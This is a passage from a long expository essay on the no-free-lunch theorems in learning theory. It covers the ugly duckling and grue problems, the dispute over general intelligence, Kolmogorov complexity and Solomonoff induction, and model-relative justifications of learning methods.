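The average number of errors also depends on the sizes of the groups. A code that sets a apart and merges b, c and d is always right about a. It makes no error on the other three if they share a label, which happens in a quarter of the labelings, and one error otherwise, so it averages 0.75 errors instead of 1. A code that merges all four inputs averages 1.25. A code that merges nothing never makes an error, so by this measure no other representation beats the trivial one, which leaves the inputs as they are,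 in any environment.

The view therefore needs a measure of learning. Suppose the learner has seen the labels of two inputs and must predict the other two. The learner averages one error across the two predictions with any code, including the trivial one, by the count in the previous section, so the 1–3 split no longer has an advantage.

### The ugly duckling

The three pairings tie because any two inputs have the same label in eight of the sixteen labelings, so merging one pair is no worse than merging another. The theorist Satosi Watanabe used this kind of counting to prove a theorem about similarity.

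Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out a problem for the natural-seeming idea that shared properties explain similarity. On this view, two peas in a pod are very alike because both are green, both are round, and so on. A predicate is what remains when we remove a name from a sentence, such as "is white" from "snow is white". If we count predicates that necessarily apply to the same things as one predicate, then a predicate of four different objects amounts to a list of the objects it is true of. There are sixteen such lists, the same sixteen as before.

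Each object satisfies eight of the sixteen predicates. Any two objects share four, and each satisfies another four that the other does not. They therefore share a third of the twelve predicates that are true of at least one of them. With n objects, any two share 2^(n−2) predicates, and the proportion is still a third. Watanabe called this the *theorem of the ugly duckling*, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

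The same is true of the eight kinds of oatmeal. Any two kinds are both tasty in 64 of the 256 environments, whether they differ only in smell or in temperature, colour and smell. So a learner that gives a new bowl the same label as the most similar bowl it has seen cannot measure similarity by counting all predicates. In the first section, the code x, y, z measured similarity by counting only three of the 256 predicates, and the code a, b, c counted a different three.

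An obvious reply is that most of the 256 predicates are not real properties. "Is hot or does not smell" is true of many bowls, but nobody would think two bowls alike because of it. Blumson considers several ways to shorten the list and finds that they tend to remove too little or too much. If we keep only predicates that are true of something, any two different things still share a third of the predicates true of either. If we keep only the most specific predicates, no two different things share any, so everything is equally unlike everything else. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed an intermediate list, which includes combinations such as "red and square" but excludes negative and either-or properties. Blumson argues that on this proposal each thing has at most one property, so different things again share none.

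Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties but weight them by how natural or important they are. This restores the difference between swans and ducklings. Resemblance then depends on the weights, and defenders of the present view say much the same about codes. The remaining disagreement is over where the weights come from. If some properties really are more natural than others, there is a reason to consider a code that reflects them better, and that reason doesn't depend on anyone's choice. It is a separate question whether learners can find out which properties those are.

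### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman, whose later work made the ugly duckling argument familiar, raised a problem about prediction. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they give different predictions for emeralds that nobody examines before the date, which are green under the first generalisation and blue under the second.

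The definition of "grue" mentions a date only for speakers who start with "green" and "blue". This answers most people's first objection, that the date makes "grue" artificial. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before the date and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. The two codes for oatmeal were symmetric in the same way.

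Grue also fits the table of pairings. A stone is early if someone examines it before the date and late otherwise, which gives four kinds: early green, late green, early blue and late blue. Ordinary colour words pair early green stones with late green ones, while "grue" and "bleen" pair early green stones with late blue ones. The third pairing separates early stones from late ones.

Suppose a jeweller finds that early green stones sell well and early blue ones badly. Sorting stones by colour gives the jeweller a reason to buy late green ones, while sorting them into grue (early green or late blue) and bleen (early blue or late green) gives a reason to buy late blue ones. The four kinds of stone could sell well or badly in sixteen ways, and on average across these the two policies do equally well.

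*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of one "logico-linguistic" type of relativity, and proves a general theorem that covers both. The ugly duckling theorem shows that, by a bare count of shared predicates, any two things are as alike as any other two. Grue shows that even after people have settled on a few words, an equally consistent vocabulary may lead to opposite predictions from the same evidence. Nearly everyone agrees that "green" is a better word than "grue" for buying emeralds, and neither argument shows otherwise. The difficulty is to say why "green" is better without relying on assumptions about emeralds.

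The point about vocabulary also poses some difficulty for the view itself. Suppose a language has no words for smell. Its speakers distinguish four kinds of oatmeal, by temperature and colour, and so count sixteen environments. A code for temperature and colour merges nothing they can tell apart, so they find it perfect in all sixteen. Speakers who also distinguish smells count 256 environments and find that the same code leads to errors in 240 of them. Which environments count as "every logically possible environment" therefore depends on which inputs someone has already decided to distinguish. Weighting environments equally is neutral between different ways of relabeling a given list of inputs, but it does not determine what should be on the list.

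### The dispute about general intelligence

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used considerations like these to argue that human intelligence is not general. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview clip from the AI Podcast, he imagines cutting the nerve from each eye to the brain and inserting a device that shuffles its roughly one million fibres in a fixed random order. The signal still contains all its information, but points that are close together in the world now map to distant places in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. LeCun holds that the patient would never learn to see as well as other people, even after an operation in infancy.

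This is the kind of relabeling that Radcliffe and Surry's theorem is about, with the brain as the method. It is a thought experiment, and LeCun offers no evidence about how much an infant would recover. But he has a good explanation of why the shuffle should do harm. Local wiring helps when neighbouring points tend to belong to the same object, and the shuffle destroys that relation. A learner with no built-in preference for neighbours would do equally well before and after the shuffle, but it would lack the advantage that local wiring gives people with ordinary eyes.

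LeCun also counts the possible functions. If each of the million fibres is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and so 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into two classes. (In the clip he gives 2^1,000,000 for the second number as well, which must be a slip.) He says that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions. He must be right, because a system with N bits of memory has at most 2^N states, so to be capable of every function it would need at least 2^1,000,000 bits, a number with 301,030 digits.

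Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a coauthor (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, extend the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do everything a human can. They regard humans as specialists who cannot perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, plays far worse than a good program. They also argue that AGI is infeasible under any definition that requires true generality, because by the no-free-lunch theorem no single method works best for every problem.

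The theorem has also been restated in terms of energy. If a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better on them. This is a different argument. The no-free-lunch theorems apply even to learners with unlimited energy and computing power, because the data do not determine the answer. The energy argument also assumes a roughly even division. A system could spend half its energy on one task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the next and so on, and every task would get some. More importantly, work on one task may help with others.

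Goldfeder and colleagues accept that last point when tasks share an underlying structure, though they warn that training on several tasks can also make performance on each of them worse. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a successful specialised system, and doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match it unless it had specialised parts. Still, they recommend that systems learn generic knowledge from unlabeled data and form a compact representation of how the world changes, because this would let them adapt quickly to new tasks. Their proposal therefore relies on a representation that is useful for many tasks, though not for every conceivable one.

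Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied to LeCun in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it has to learn. But he claimed that a general system has an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He had in mind a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and said that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines.

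The two positions conflict less than their tone suggests, because Hassabis is talking about what a system could do with unlimited resources and LeCun about what it can do with the resources it has. Goldfeder and colleagues respond similarly. They do not think it obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that even if brains are, finite memory, time and attention restrict them to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

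Hassabis's claim needs some qualification even without those limits. If "learning anything computable" means eventually predicting any computable sequence, Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no computer can do it. A computer can run any program it is given, but that is a weaker kind of generality than being able to learn which program to run. Hassabis's main distinction is unaffected, because a system can learn a huge range of things without being able to learn everything.

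### From "no best" to "none reliable"

As it stands, the three-step argument in the first section doesn't establish its conclusion that no representation is reliable everywhere, because someone can keep the same representation and change the learner.

The conclusion follows if a single learner has to use the code in every environment, because the code and learner then form one method, and the worst-case theorem applies to it. It also follows for codes that merge inputs, since any two merged inputs have different labels in half of all labelings, and no learner can make up for that. A defender of the view can fairly add that the freedom to change the learner is of little use to someone who doesn't know which learner suits the environment, a problem that representations are supposed to help with.

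A code can be reliable without being the best. A map in miles and a map in kilometres are equally good, so neither is the best, but travellers can rely on both. Proving that no code is best therefore doesn't prove that every code is bad. Proving that a code is close to the best also wouldn't show that it is reliable. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a predictor that no realistic alternative can substantially beat, but concede that nobody can be sure it will predict accurately.

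*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) puts the view more strongly, saying that any algorithm that does well on some tasks "must necessarily perform poorly" on the others. This is partly right if all environments are weighted equally, but performance on the others can be only slightly worse than average. Suppose a learner has tasted four bowls, one from each pair that differs only in smell, and predicts that the other bowl in each pair tastes the same. In the 16 environments where smell makes no difference, all four predictions are right. Like any learner, it averages two errors per environment across all 256 environments, or 512 in total. All of these errors occur in the other 240 environments, where the average is therefore about 2.13 instead of two.

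Guessing by coin toss would average two errors. A learner that makes no errors in 16 environments therefore averages about an eighth of an error more than a coin toss in each of the others. With 40 features instead of three, the environments where one feature makes no difference are such a small share of the total that the increase elsewhere would be far too small to measure. The learner does poorly in those other environments on average, as does every other learner.

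Majumdar also proves that if an opponent can choose any weights for a finite list of tasks, the average score a system can guarantee is its score on its worst task. Majumdar concludes that no system can count as general regardless of the weights. This conclusion also requires that every system do badly on at least one task on the list, because a system that scores 80% on each task averages 80% under any weighting.

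Another of Majumdar's theorems covers a task that the system always fails, where the damage depends on the task's weight. Suppose a system must pass at least 95% of tasks to count as general, and it does. If 6% of the weight moves to a task it always fails, it no longer meets the standard. The theorem shows how easily a pass-or-fail label can change, but the share of tasks the system passes has fallen by at most six percentage points.

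Every method fails in some environment. To conclude from this that no method is reliable where it matters, one must also assume that the environments where a method fails carry a substantial share of the weight among those anyone is likely to meet. If all environments count equally, this assumption holds, because in almost all of them the seen cases are no guide to the unseen ones. If they do not count equally, whether it holds depends on the environments and the method.

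The past success of people's codes is not enough reason to dismiss equal weights. Ebtekar and colleagues' result about past tasks implies that, if all sequences count equally, success at the first nine inns is no evidence about the tenth. Past success supports a code only for someone who already gives more weight to sequences in which success continues, and defenders of the view can reasonably ask what justifies that extra weight.

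## The view that real environments share enough structure for one method

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real environments share enough structure for a single learner to do well in many that look quite different from one another. To show how severe it is to assume that all sequences are equally likely, they point out that under this assumption, a 0 is as likely as a 1 even after a million 1s in a row. This is one reason to give extra weight to environments where patterns continue.

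### Nearly every environment is noise

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The shortest program that outputs the results of a million coin tosses is usually about as long as one that contains the whole list.

Few strings can be produced by a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of at most n − k bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^(k−1) has a program at least k bits shorter than itself. With k = 21, that is fewer than one in a million, however long the strings are. A list of yes-or-no labels is also a string of bits, so an average that counts all environments equally is taken almost entirely over environments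 with no regularity that a program could use.

Real data look very different. Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, to shrink a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the decompression program. When they shuffled the data first, the result was 836.7 megabytes. Recorded speech came to 8.36 gigabytes, or 9.69 gigabytes when shuffled first. A file can also shrink because its format wastes space, but shuffling does not remove that waste, so it cannot explain these differences.

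Product reviews have structure, but the no-free-lunch theorems for learning concern labels, and orderly inputs could still have random labels. The case against weighting all possible problems equally therefore also needs evidence about labels.

### Wolpert's reply

Wolpert accepts that the real weights of the environments may be unequal, but holds that we cannot choose a method from this fact alone. He supports this with a theorem that every search method has the same expected performance when we average over all possible ways to weight the environments. A method that does better than another under some weightings must therefore do correspondingly worse under the rest.

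The three-day oatmeal problem shows how this works for prediction. One rule guessed that each day would be the same as the day before, and the other guessed the opposite. We can pair each history with the one that starts the same way but changes exactly where the first one stays the same: TTT with TNT, TTN with TNN, NTT with NNT, and NTN with NNN. Switching from one history in a pair to the other swaps the two rules' numbers of wrong guesses. So if we take any weighting that favours one rule and swap the weights within each pair, we get a weighting that favours the other rule by the same margin.

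But averaging over all weightings does little to justify equal weights, because that average gives each environment the same weight. The new theorem therefore has the same content as the old one. Someone who sees no reason to count all environments equally has no more reason to count all weightings equally, since a mirror image can exist without being as likely as the original.

Still, Wolpert is right that "the weights are unequal" is too weak a premise. Someone who knows only this about the oatmeal has no reason to prefer either rule. The defender of a single method has to show which environments have more weight and that some learner's bias favours them. Goldblum and colleagues try to show both, using complexity as the common measure.

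### From incompressible labels to chance

Their first step is a theorem that links complexity to learning. Suppose a dataset has n inputs, each with one of C labels, and a classifier p assigns a probability to every possible label for each input. Someone who has the inputs and the classifier can encode the true labels compactly by using shorter codewords for more probable labels. A label with probability r takes log₂(1/r) bits, so a label with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a label with probability 1/4 takes two. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, comes within two bits of the sum of these lengths over all n labels.

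The *cross-entropy* of the classifier, CE, is the average of ln(1/r), where r is the probability it gives to the true label. A classifier that gives all C labels the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln C, which is the chance level. One bit is ln 2 nats, so encoding the n labels takes about n·CE/ln 2 bits.

The classifier itself takes K(p) bits. A program that contains both parts must also mark where the first one ends, which takes about 2 log₂K(p) bits more. If K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the labels from the inputs, then

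K(Y|X) ≤ n·CE/ln 2 + K(p) + 2 log₂K(p) + c,

where c is a small constant that depends on the programming language.

Now suppose the labels are random. There are Cⁿ possible labelings, and by the earlier count few of them have short programs. With probability at least 1 − δ, K(Y|X) is greater than n log₂C − log₂(1/δ), minus another small constant that we can include in c. Putting the two inequalities together gives

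CE ≥ ln C − (ln 2/n)(K(p) + 2 log₂K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c).

This holds for every classifier at once. Suppose coin tosses determine a million yes-or-no labels, and a classifier takes 80,000 bits (ten kilobytes) to describe. Except in very rare cases, it can save at most about 8% of the million bits needed to encode the labels by pure guessing.

Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one covers labels that the classifier has already seen, so a larger classifier can escape the bound by memorising them. The same reasoning also applies to unseen labels. Suppose a learner with 20,000 bits of code sees the first thousand labels. Anyone with the inputs can reconstruct its classifier from those labels and the learner's code, which together take about 21,000 bits. The classifier can therefore save only about 2% on the remaining 999,000 labels.

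Compressible labels remove this obstacle, but they do not guarantee success. The sequence that Putnam constructed against a given program has a short description, and that program is still wrong about every digit. What helps is a learner that prefers short classifiers. Suppose the examples are n independent draws from one distribution. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of any classifier on new cases exceeds its error rate on the examples by at most

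√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n),

where K is now the length of a program for the classifier that marks its own end. For a program of 10,000 bits and a million examples, this is about six percentage points when δ is 1%. The bound covers infinitely many possible classifiers, because it charges each one for its length. But it limits only the gap between old and new cases. Whether any short classifier fits the old cases in the first place depends on the environment.

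### What the experiments measured

In 2023, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real labels are compressible, using tables of data from OpenML, an online repository. They trimmed the tables until every label was equally common, so that a classifier couldn't save space by always predicting the most common one. They then trained small neural networks in which only 250 to 2,000 numbers could vary, and rounded those numbers to save space. The total size included the encoded labels, the network's parameters and the decoding program. For most of the tables, this total was well below the n log₂C bits needed for n random labels drawn from C classes.

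They did the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a plain list of the labels takes about 21 kilobytes. The code for the network and the decoder took about 2.5 kilobytes. Even with the parameters and the remaining misfit added, the total was smaller than the plain list. This rules out, with extremely high confidence, that the labels were drawn uniformly at random.

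Another experiment tested a type of learner on data that seemed unsuited to it. A *convolutional network* applies the same small filters all over an image, which is useful when neighbouring pixels are related. Goldblum and colleagues gave such networks tables about matters like airline delays and clicks on advertisements, with each column turned into a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special relation to one another. The networks still did well on new cases, and the error bound based on their compressed size was close to their actual error rates.

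This is a little like LeCun's shuffled optic nerve, except that a table has no original arrangement to restore. It suggests that a useless assumption about neighbouring inputs need not prevent learning, but showing that the assumption was harmless would require a comparison with an otherwise similar learner that lacked it.

The same researchers tested which number sequences a language model treats as more probable. They built the sequences from short formulas that could contain addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. They measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, assigned to each sequence, cut off at 30 digits. The probability fell exponentially with complexity.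 The largest version of the model, with 175 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to simple sequences than a much smaller version did.

GPT-3 could have acquired this preference from the text it was trained on, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters and no training. They generated a million sequences of ten zeros and ones, each from a new set of random parameters. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained networks also produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones.

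This effect is small in untrained networks. For sequences of 100 digits, the average complexity was 98.36 with coin tosses, about 98.00 with untrained networks and between 46 and 61 with trained ones. With 100,000 sequences from each source, chance cannot explain the difference between the first two figures, but nearly all of the trained models' preference for low complexity came from training.

The two results for untrained networks are compatible, because a network could strongly favour a few very repetitive sequences while its output as a whole remained almost as complex as noise. Coin tosses practically never produce a sequence of a single repeated digit. If one in 270 of the network's sequences were of this kind, that alone would lower the average complexity by 0.36.

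Ebtekar and colleagues describe more recent work on how neural networks themselves might produce the preference for simplicity. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search for settings that fit the data therefore tends to find simpler functions. Arthur Jacot found another possible mechanism in 2026. Under certain assumptions, a measure of the size of a network's parameters is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that does the same job. It is unclear whether ordinary training keeps this measure small. Nobody has yet shown that either mechanism favours short programs in general, which can loop and use memory in ways that a small circuit cannot.

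Goldblum and colleagues also note that a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3, performs a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many procedures that have very short programs. A network's bias toward functions that are simple for it to represent is therefore only partly a bias toward low Kolmogorov complexity.

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute that real datasets and neural networks share a preference for low complexity, but they raise the more basic question of "low complexity relative to what, and why". Inferring what future datasets will be like from past ones is itself induction, so the corollary about past tasks applies to it. Goldblum and colleagues concede that nobody can prove mathematically what real datasets are like. There may also be a selection effect, since researchers have little reason to publish and reuse a dataset on which every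 method fails.

The experiments are still evidence against the claim that each kind of problem needs a specially designed learner, which people often cite the theorems to support. A vision network can predict airline delays, even if nobody can justify the belief that it will keep working.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's 1964 predictor applies the preference for short programs to every program that a universal computer can run. Fair coin flips determine the bits of the computer's program. The program begins with a given string of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so a given short program is more likely than a given long one. M(x) is the probability that the computer's output starts with the digits x. Given x, the predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next digit being 1.

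The result is a weighted average of the output of all programs that make predictions. Each program's starting weight depends on its length. After each digit, we multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave that digit and then rescale all the weights, so programs that make bad predictions quickly lose influence.

The performance guarantee follows from the fact that a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. If program i gives the whole sequence x the probability νᵢ(x), then M(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x). Taking logarithms,

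log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/νᵢ(x)) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The left side is the predictor's total loss, where the loss on each prediction is log₂(1/r) and r is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. The first term on the right is the program's loss. The difference between the two losses is the predictor's *regret* relative to that program. If a program has weight 2^−100, the regret is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence continues.

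Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter give a more intuitive version in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). Suppose the true sequence follows a fixed rule with weight 2^−100. Over the whole infinite sequence, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong digits add up to at most ln(2^100), or about 69, so they must shrink towards zero. If the rule involves chance, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the predictions approach the true probabilities.

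This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. If fair coin tosses determine the sequence, no program can do better than chance, and the predictor learns to give both digits a probability of about a half. Wolpert says that work in this tradition assumes a particular weighting of environments and then finds that some learners do better under it, which is "completely consistent" with his theorems. That accurately describes any claim that the predictor will do well in the actual world. But the bound on regret holds for every sequence without any weighting of environments, and the weights that appear in it are the predictor's own.

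Whether the predictor does well depends on whether some program does. Sterkenburg points out that saying all the sequences we meet are computable requires a contentious view of nature. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who said that nature, as far as he knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

Statisticians can only use computable methods, which causes a separate problem. To calculate M(x), we would have to know which programs will eventually output x, and no program can determine this in general. We can run all the programs in parallel and add each one's share when it produces x, so that our estimate of M(x) rises towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can go up or down as they improve, and we can't tell in general how close it is to the true value.

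Sterkenburg argues that the predictor's incomputability weakens its claim to be universal. The predictor was compared only with programs because people can use only computable methods. It does as well as any of those methods, up to a constant, but by the same standard it is not a possible method itself.

A usable version would have to ignore programs that take too long to run. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), such prediction can be efficient if it is feasible to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only programs that finish within a time limit. That feasibility is an assumption. The paper also notes that even the original predictor needs a sequence sufficiently longer than the description of whatever generates it.

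### Short in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. One language could have a one-word command for a sequence that takes a thousand words to describe in another. This is the problem of "green" and "grue" again, because either can be the shorter expression, depending on the language.

The usual answer is the *invariance theorem*. Any general programming language can run programs written in another, given an interpreter, which is a program that translates. Changing the language therefore adds at most the length of an interpreter to any string's complexity. According to *The Relativity of Induction* (2020), the data will therefore override the effect of the language after finitely many steps.

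"Finitely many" can be a lot. For the eight kinds of oatmeal, the labels take only eight bits, so an interpreter of a few hundred bytes can put the 256 environments in any order of complexity. The same can happen with more data. As Ebtekar and colleagues report, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that for any fixed length, we can choose a universal computer that gives the predictor almost any initial probabilities we like for sequences of that length. The guarantee still holds, but only for the distant future.

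*Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) points out that choosing the simplest language leads to a regress, since we would need a measure of simplicity to choose a measure of simplicity.

Sven Neth combines the worries about language and computability in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). Defenders answer the first by saying that all versions of the predictor agree in the long run, and the second by saying that we can use computable approximations. But no computable approximation behaves like the original in the long run, so they cannot give both answers. An approximation may still work well, but the theorems about the original predictor would not explain why.

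### Preferring what is accessible

Ebtekar and colleagues respond to the problem of language by replacing simplicity with *accessibility*. They want a predictor to do nearly as well as any method that someone in its position could find and use. It doesn't have to match a clairvoyant method, because nobody could have chosen that method. The idea comes from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whose theory is discussed in "The view that a method is justified only relative to stated assumptions".

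What is accessible depends on what someone already has. To give someone the text of *Hamlet*, we might have to send the whole play. If they have the right software, a compressed file is enough, and if they know the play by heart, the title is enough. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything available to a predictor its *information vantage point*. In their formal model, this is a long string q that the universal computer can consult while it runs a program. Whether a program is short then depends on q. If q contains interpreters for all the languages the predictor knows, a program needs only a short pointer to use any of them.

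The new predictor, M^q, is Solomonoff's with access to q. Suppose a rival predictor runs a program p. A universal predictor with access to p can simply run it, so it does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. Giving it access to q as well also costs at most a constant. So the rival can beat M^q only by as much as M^q would gain from access to p:

regret of M^q relative to p ≤ log₂(M^(p,q)(x)/M^q(x)) + constant.

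The logarithm measures how many bits of information p contains about the data x that q does not. So p can do much better than q only if it already contains information about x that q lacks.

Suppose the data are the results of 380 football matches, which are as unpredictable as coin tosses to anyone with access to q. A rival with all the results written into its code can gain about 380 bits. Another rival's code may contain a million random bits. The bound based on code length would allow a regret of a million bits, but the new bound is close to zero because those bits carry no information about the matches.

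A second theorem limits how much information about the results can be gained by using q to write another program. If the writing procedure takes r bits, the new program has on average at most about r more bits of information about x than q does, even if the procedure uses random numbers. A short procedure therefore cannot be expected to produce a program much better than q.

This largely avoids the charge of circularity, because the bound holds for every sequence, including one that an opponent chooses, and so does not depend on past success. But the bound only compares M^q with accessible methods, so if all of them fail in some environment, M^q may fail there too. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a bound against all rivals, accessible or not, for environments that a computable process generates. The regret then depends on how complex that process is from the predictor's vantage point. They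 put less faith in this result, because our information does not guarantee that the environment is simple.

Part of the problem of language remains. The constants still depend on the underlying computer, although Ebtekar and colleagues argue that people could agree on one that keeps them small. More importantly, different vantage points favour different predictions. In the earlier example with 19 inputs, a learner like us can guess after the first observation that the function returns its input unchanged, but cannot arrive at the rival cubic until it has seen all three observations. The cubic would be the obvious guess for a learner that already had it in q. Accessibility explains why people prefer the first function, and why they could not have done much better as judged from their own vantage point, but it gives no reason to think that the functions found in the world are the ones accessible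 from there.

The theorem also applies only to the logarithmic loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving both digits a probability of about a half. If the predictor must pick a digit and we count mistakes, Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which M^q is wrong every time. Either the rule of always picking 0 or the rule of always picking 1 would be right at least half the time on that sequence, although neither rule contains any information about it. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, since its construction depends on M^q, which no computer can calculate. They leave a bound for other kinds of loss to future work, so the guarantee does not yet cover decisions that require committing to one option.

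### One representation or one learner

Most of this evidence is about a single learner. In both Solomonoff's predictor and M^q, each program that contributes to the prediction can process the data in its own way, so neither has one fixed map from inputs to codes.

The same is true of an experiment in which Goldblum and colleagues combined two vision networks. GoogLeNet is relatively small and does well with little data, while ViT is large and needs more. They averaged their outputs with an adjustable weight, and penalised weight on ViT so that the combination would use it only where it helped. The table gives the share of test images that each classified correctly. ImageNet has many more photographs than the other two datasets.

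| Dataset | GoogLeNet | ViT | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 72.0% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% | 48.1% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet | 69.8% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The combination matches the better network on two datasets and falls three points short on the third. So one procedure can replace a choice that people usually make by hand, with a modest loss in performance. But the networks had different parameters for each dataset and therefore computed different image features. The convolutional networks likewise learned each table separately.

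GPT-3 comes closer to a single representation, because the same parameters handled every number sequence. But it also became more confident as it saw more of a sequence, so it was in part a learner that adapted to each one. (Whether separately trained networks end up with similar codes is a different question, which "Whether good representations of the actual world agree" discusses.)

A universal representation that stored every representation a universal learner could build would be useless, because the user would still have to pick one, and picking it takes as much information as building it. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss a similar idea, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible 410-page books. The library is useless as a source of information, because directions to a particular book are as long as the book itself.

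The choice of code matters less for a universal learner. Suppose we describe the oatmeal to Solomonoff's predictor with the features a, b and c instead of x, y and z. A short program translates between the two codes, so the change can add only a constant to the predictor's regret relative to any program, even over an endless series of bowls. In the long run, the predictor does almost equally well with any two codes that short programs can translate into each other. This is possible because it has unlimited time to try every translation. A learner with limited time may never find the right one, so it can still do much better with one code than with another.

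## The view that a method is justified only relative to stated assumptions

Anyone who chooses a code for a learner with limited time makes an assumption about the environment. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that mathematics cannot guarantee that this assumption is true, but deny that all learners are therefore equally unjustified. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learner as a function of the data alone, so any bias must be part of the learner, and a critic can always ask what justifies it. But many standard learners take two inputs, the data and a *model*, a set of hypotheses that the user thinks worth trying. The user's bias goes into the model, and we can reasonably ask only that the learner make good use of whatever model it receives.

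### Learners with two inputs

*Empirical risk minimisation* is the simplest learner of this kind. It returns the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. In the first section, the learner that looked for a single feature matching every verdict on the oatmeal worked this way. Its model contained only three hypotheses, one for each feature, and changing the code from x, y and z to a, b and c replaced all three. With a model of all 256 labelings, the learner would have had no basis for predictions about unseen bowls.

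A choice of representation is therefore often a choice of model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of the support vector machine, which seems to take only data as input. But its user also chooses a *kernel*, a fixed measure of similarity between data points, which is equivalent to a fixed set of features. The machine then fits a weighted sum of these features that separates the labels well. If we count the kernel as an input, the machine is a general method, and much of its bias comes from the user's choice of kernel.

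The earlier bounds for fixed lists of rules showed that, with enough examples, the hypothesis with the fewest errors is close to the best on the list, and the one with the most errors is close to the worst. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The error rate of one fixed hypothesis on n independent examples differs from its true error rate by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). With F hypotheses, the probability that at least one is off by more than t is at most F times this bound. Because the exponential shrinks so quickly as n grows, a million hypotheses need only about twice as many examples as a thousand.

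If the two rules are equally justified, then a method that leads to the best predictions available from a model is no better than one that leads to the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this "an aberration".

They defend cross-validation in the same way, with a list of learners in place of a list of hypotheses. If the user trains m learners on half of n examples and uses the other half to choose between them, the expected error rate of the chosen learner is at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best one. Suppose a user has 10,000 examples and doesn't know how many neighbours a nearest-neighbour learner should consult. There are at most 5,000 possibilities, so the expected error rate is at most about three percentage points higher than with the best number. This doesn't help the user choose the measure of similarity that determines which examples are neighbours, unless the list also includes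 learners with different measures.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, uses two simple learners to show that cross-validation can do worse than guessing in cases where its reverse, which picks the learner with the most errors on held-out data, does better than guessing. The first learner predicts that every unseen bowl has the more common label in the data, and the second predicts the less common one. Suppose that every kind of bowl in the data is tasty and every other kind is nasty. Cross-validation picks the first learner because it was right about all the held-out bowls, but that learner is then wrong about every new kind, while the second learner, which the reverse picks, is right about them all.

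The guarantee assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new cases, which makes such bad luck very unlikely. If half of all bowls served are nasty, a random sample of 100 misses all of them with probability 2^−100. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that trust in past performance is itself a kind of bias, which comes with this sampling assumption. The assumption is sometimes false. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of drug discovery. Because laboratory tests are expensive, chemists test only a few carefully chosen compounds, which are not a random sample of the compounds that a learner has to assess.

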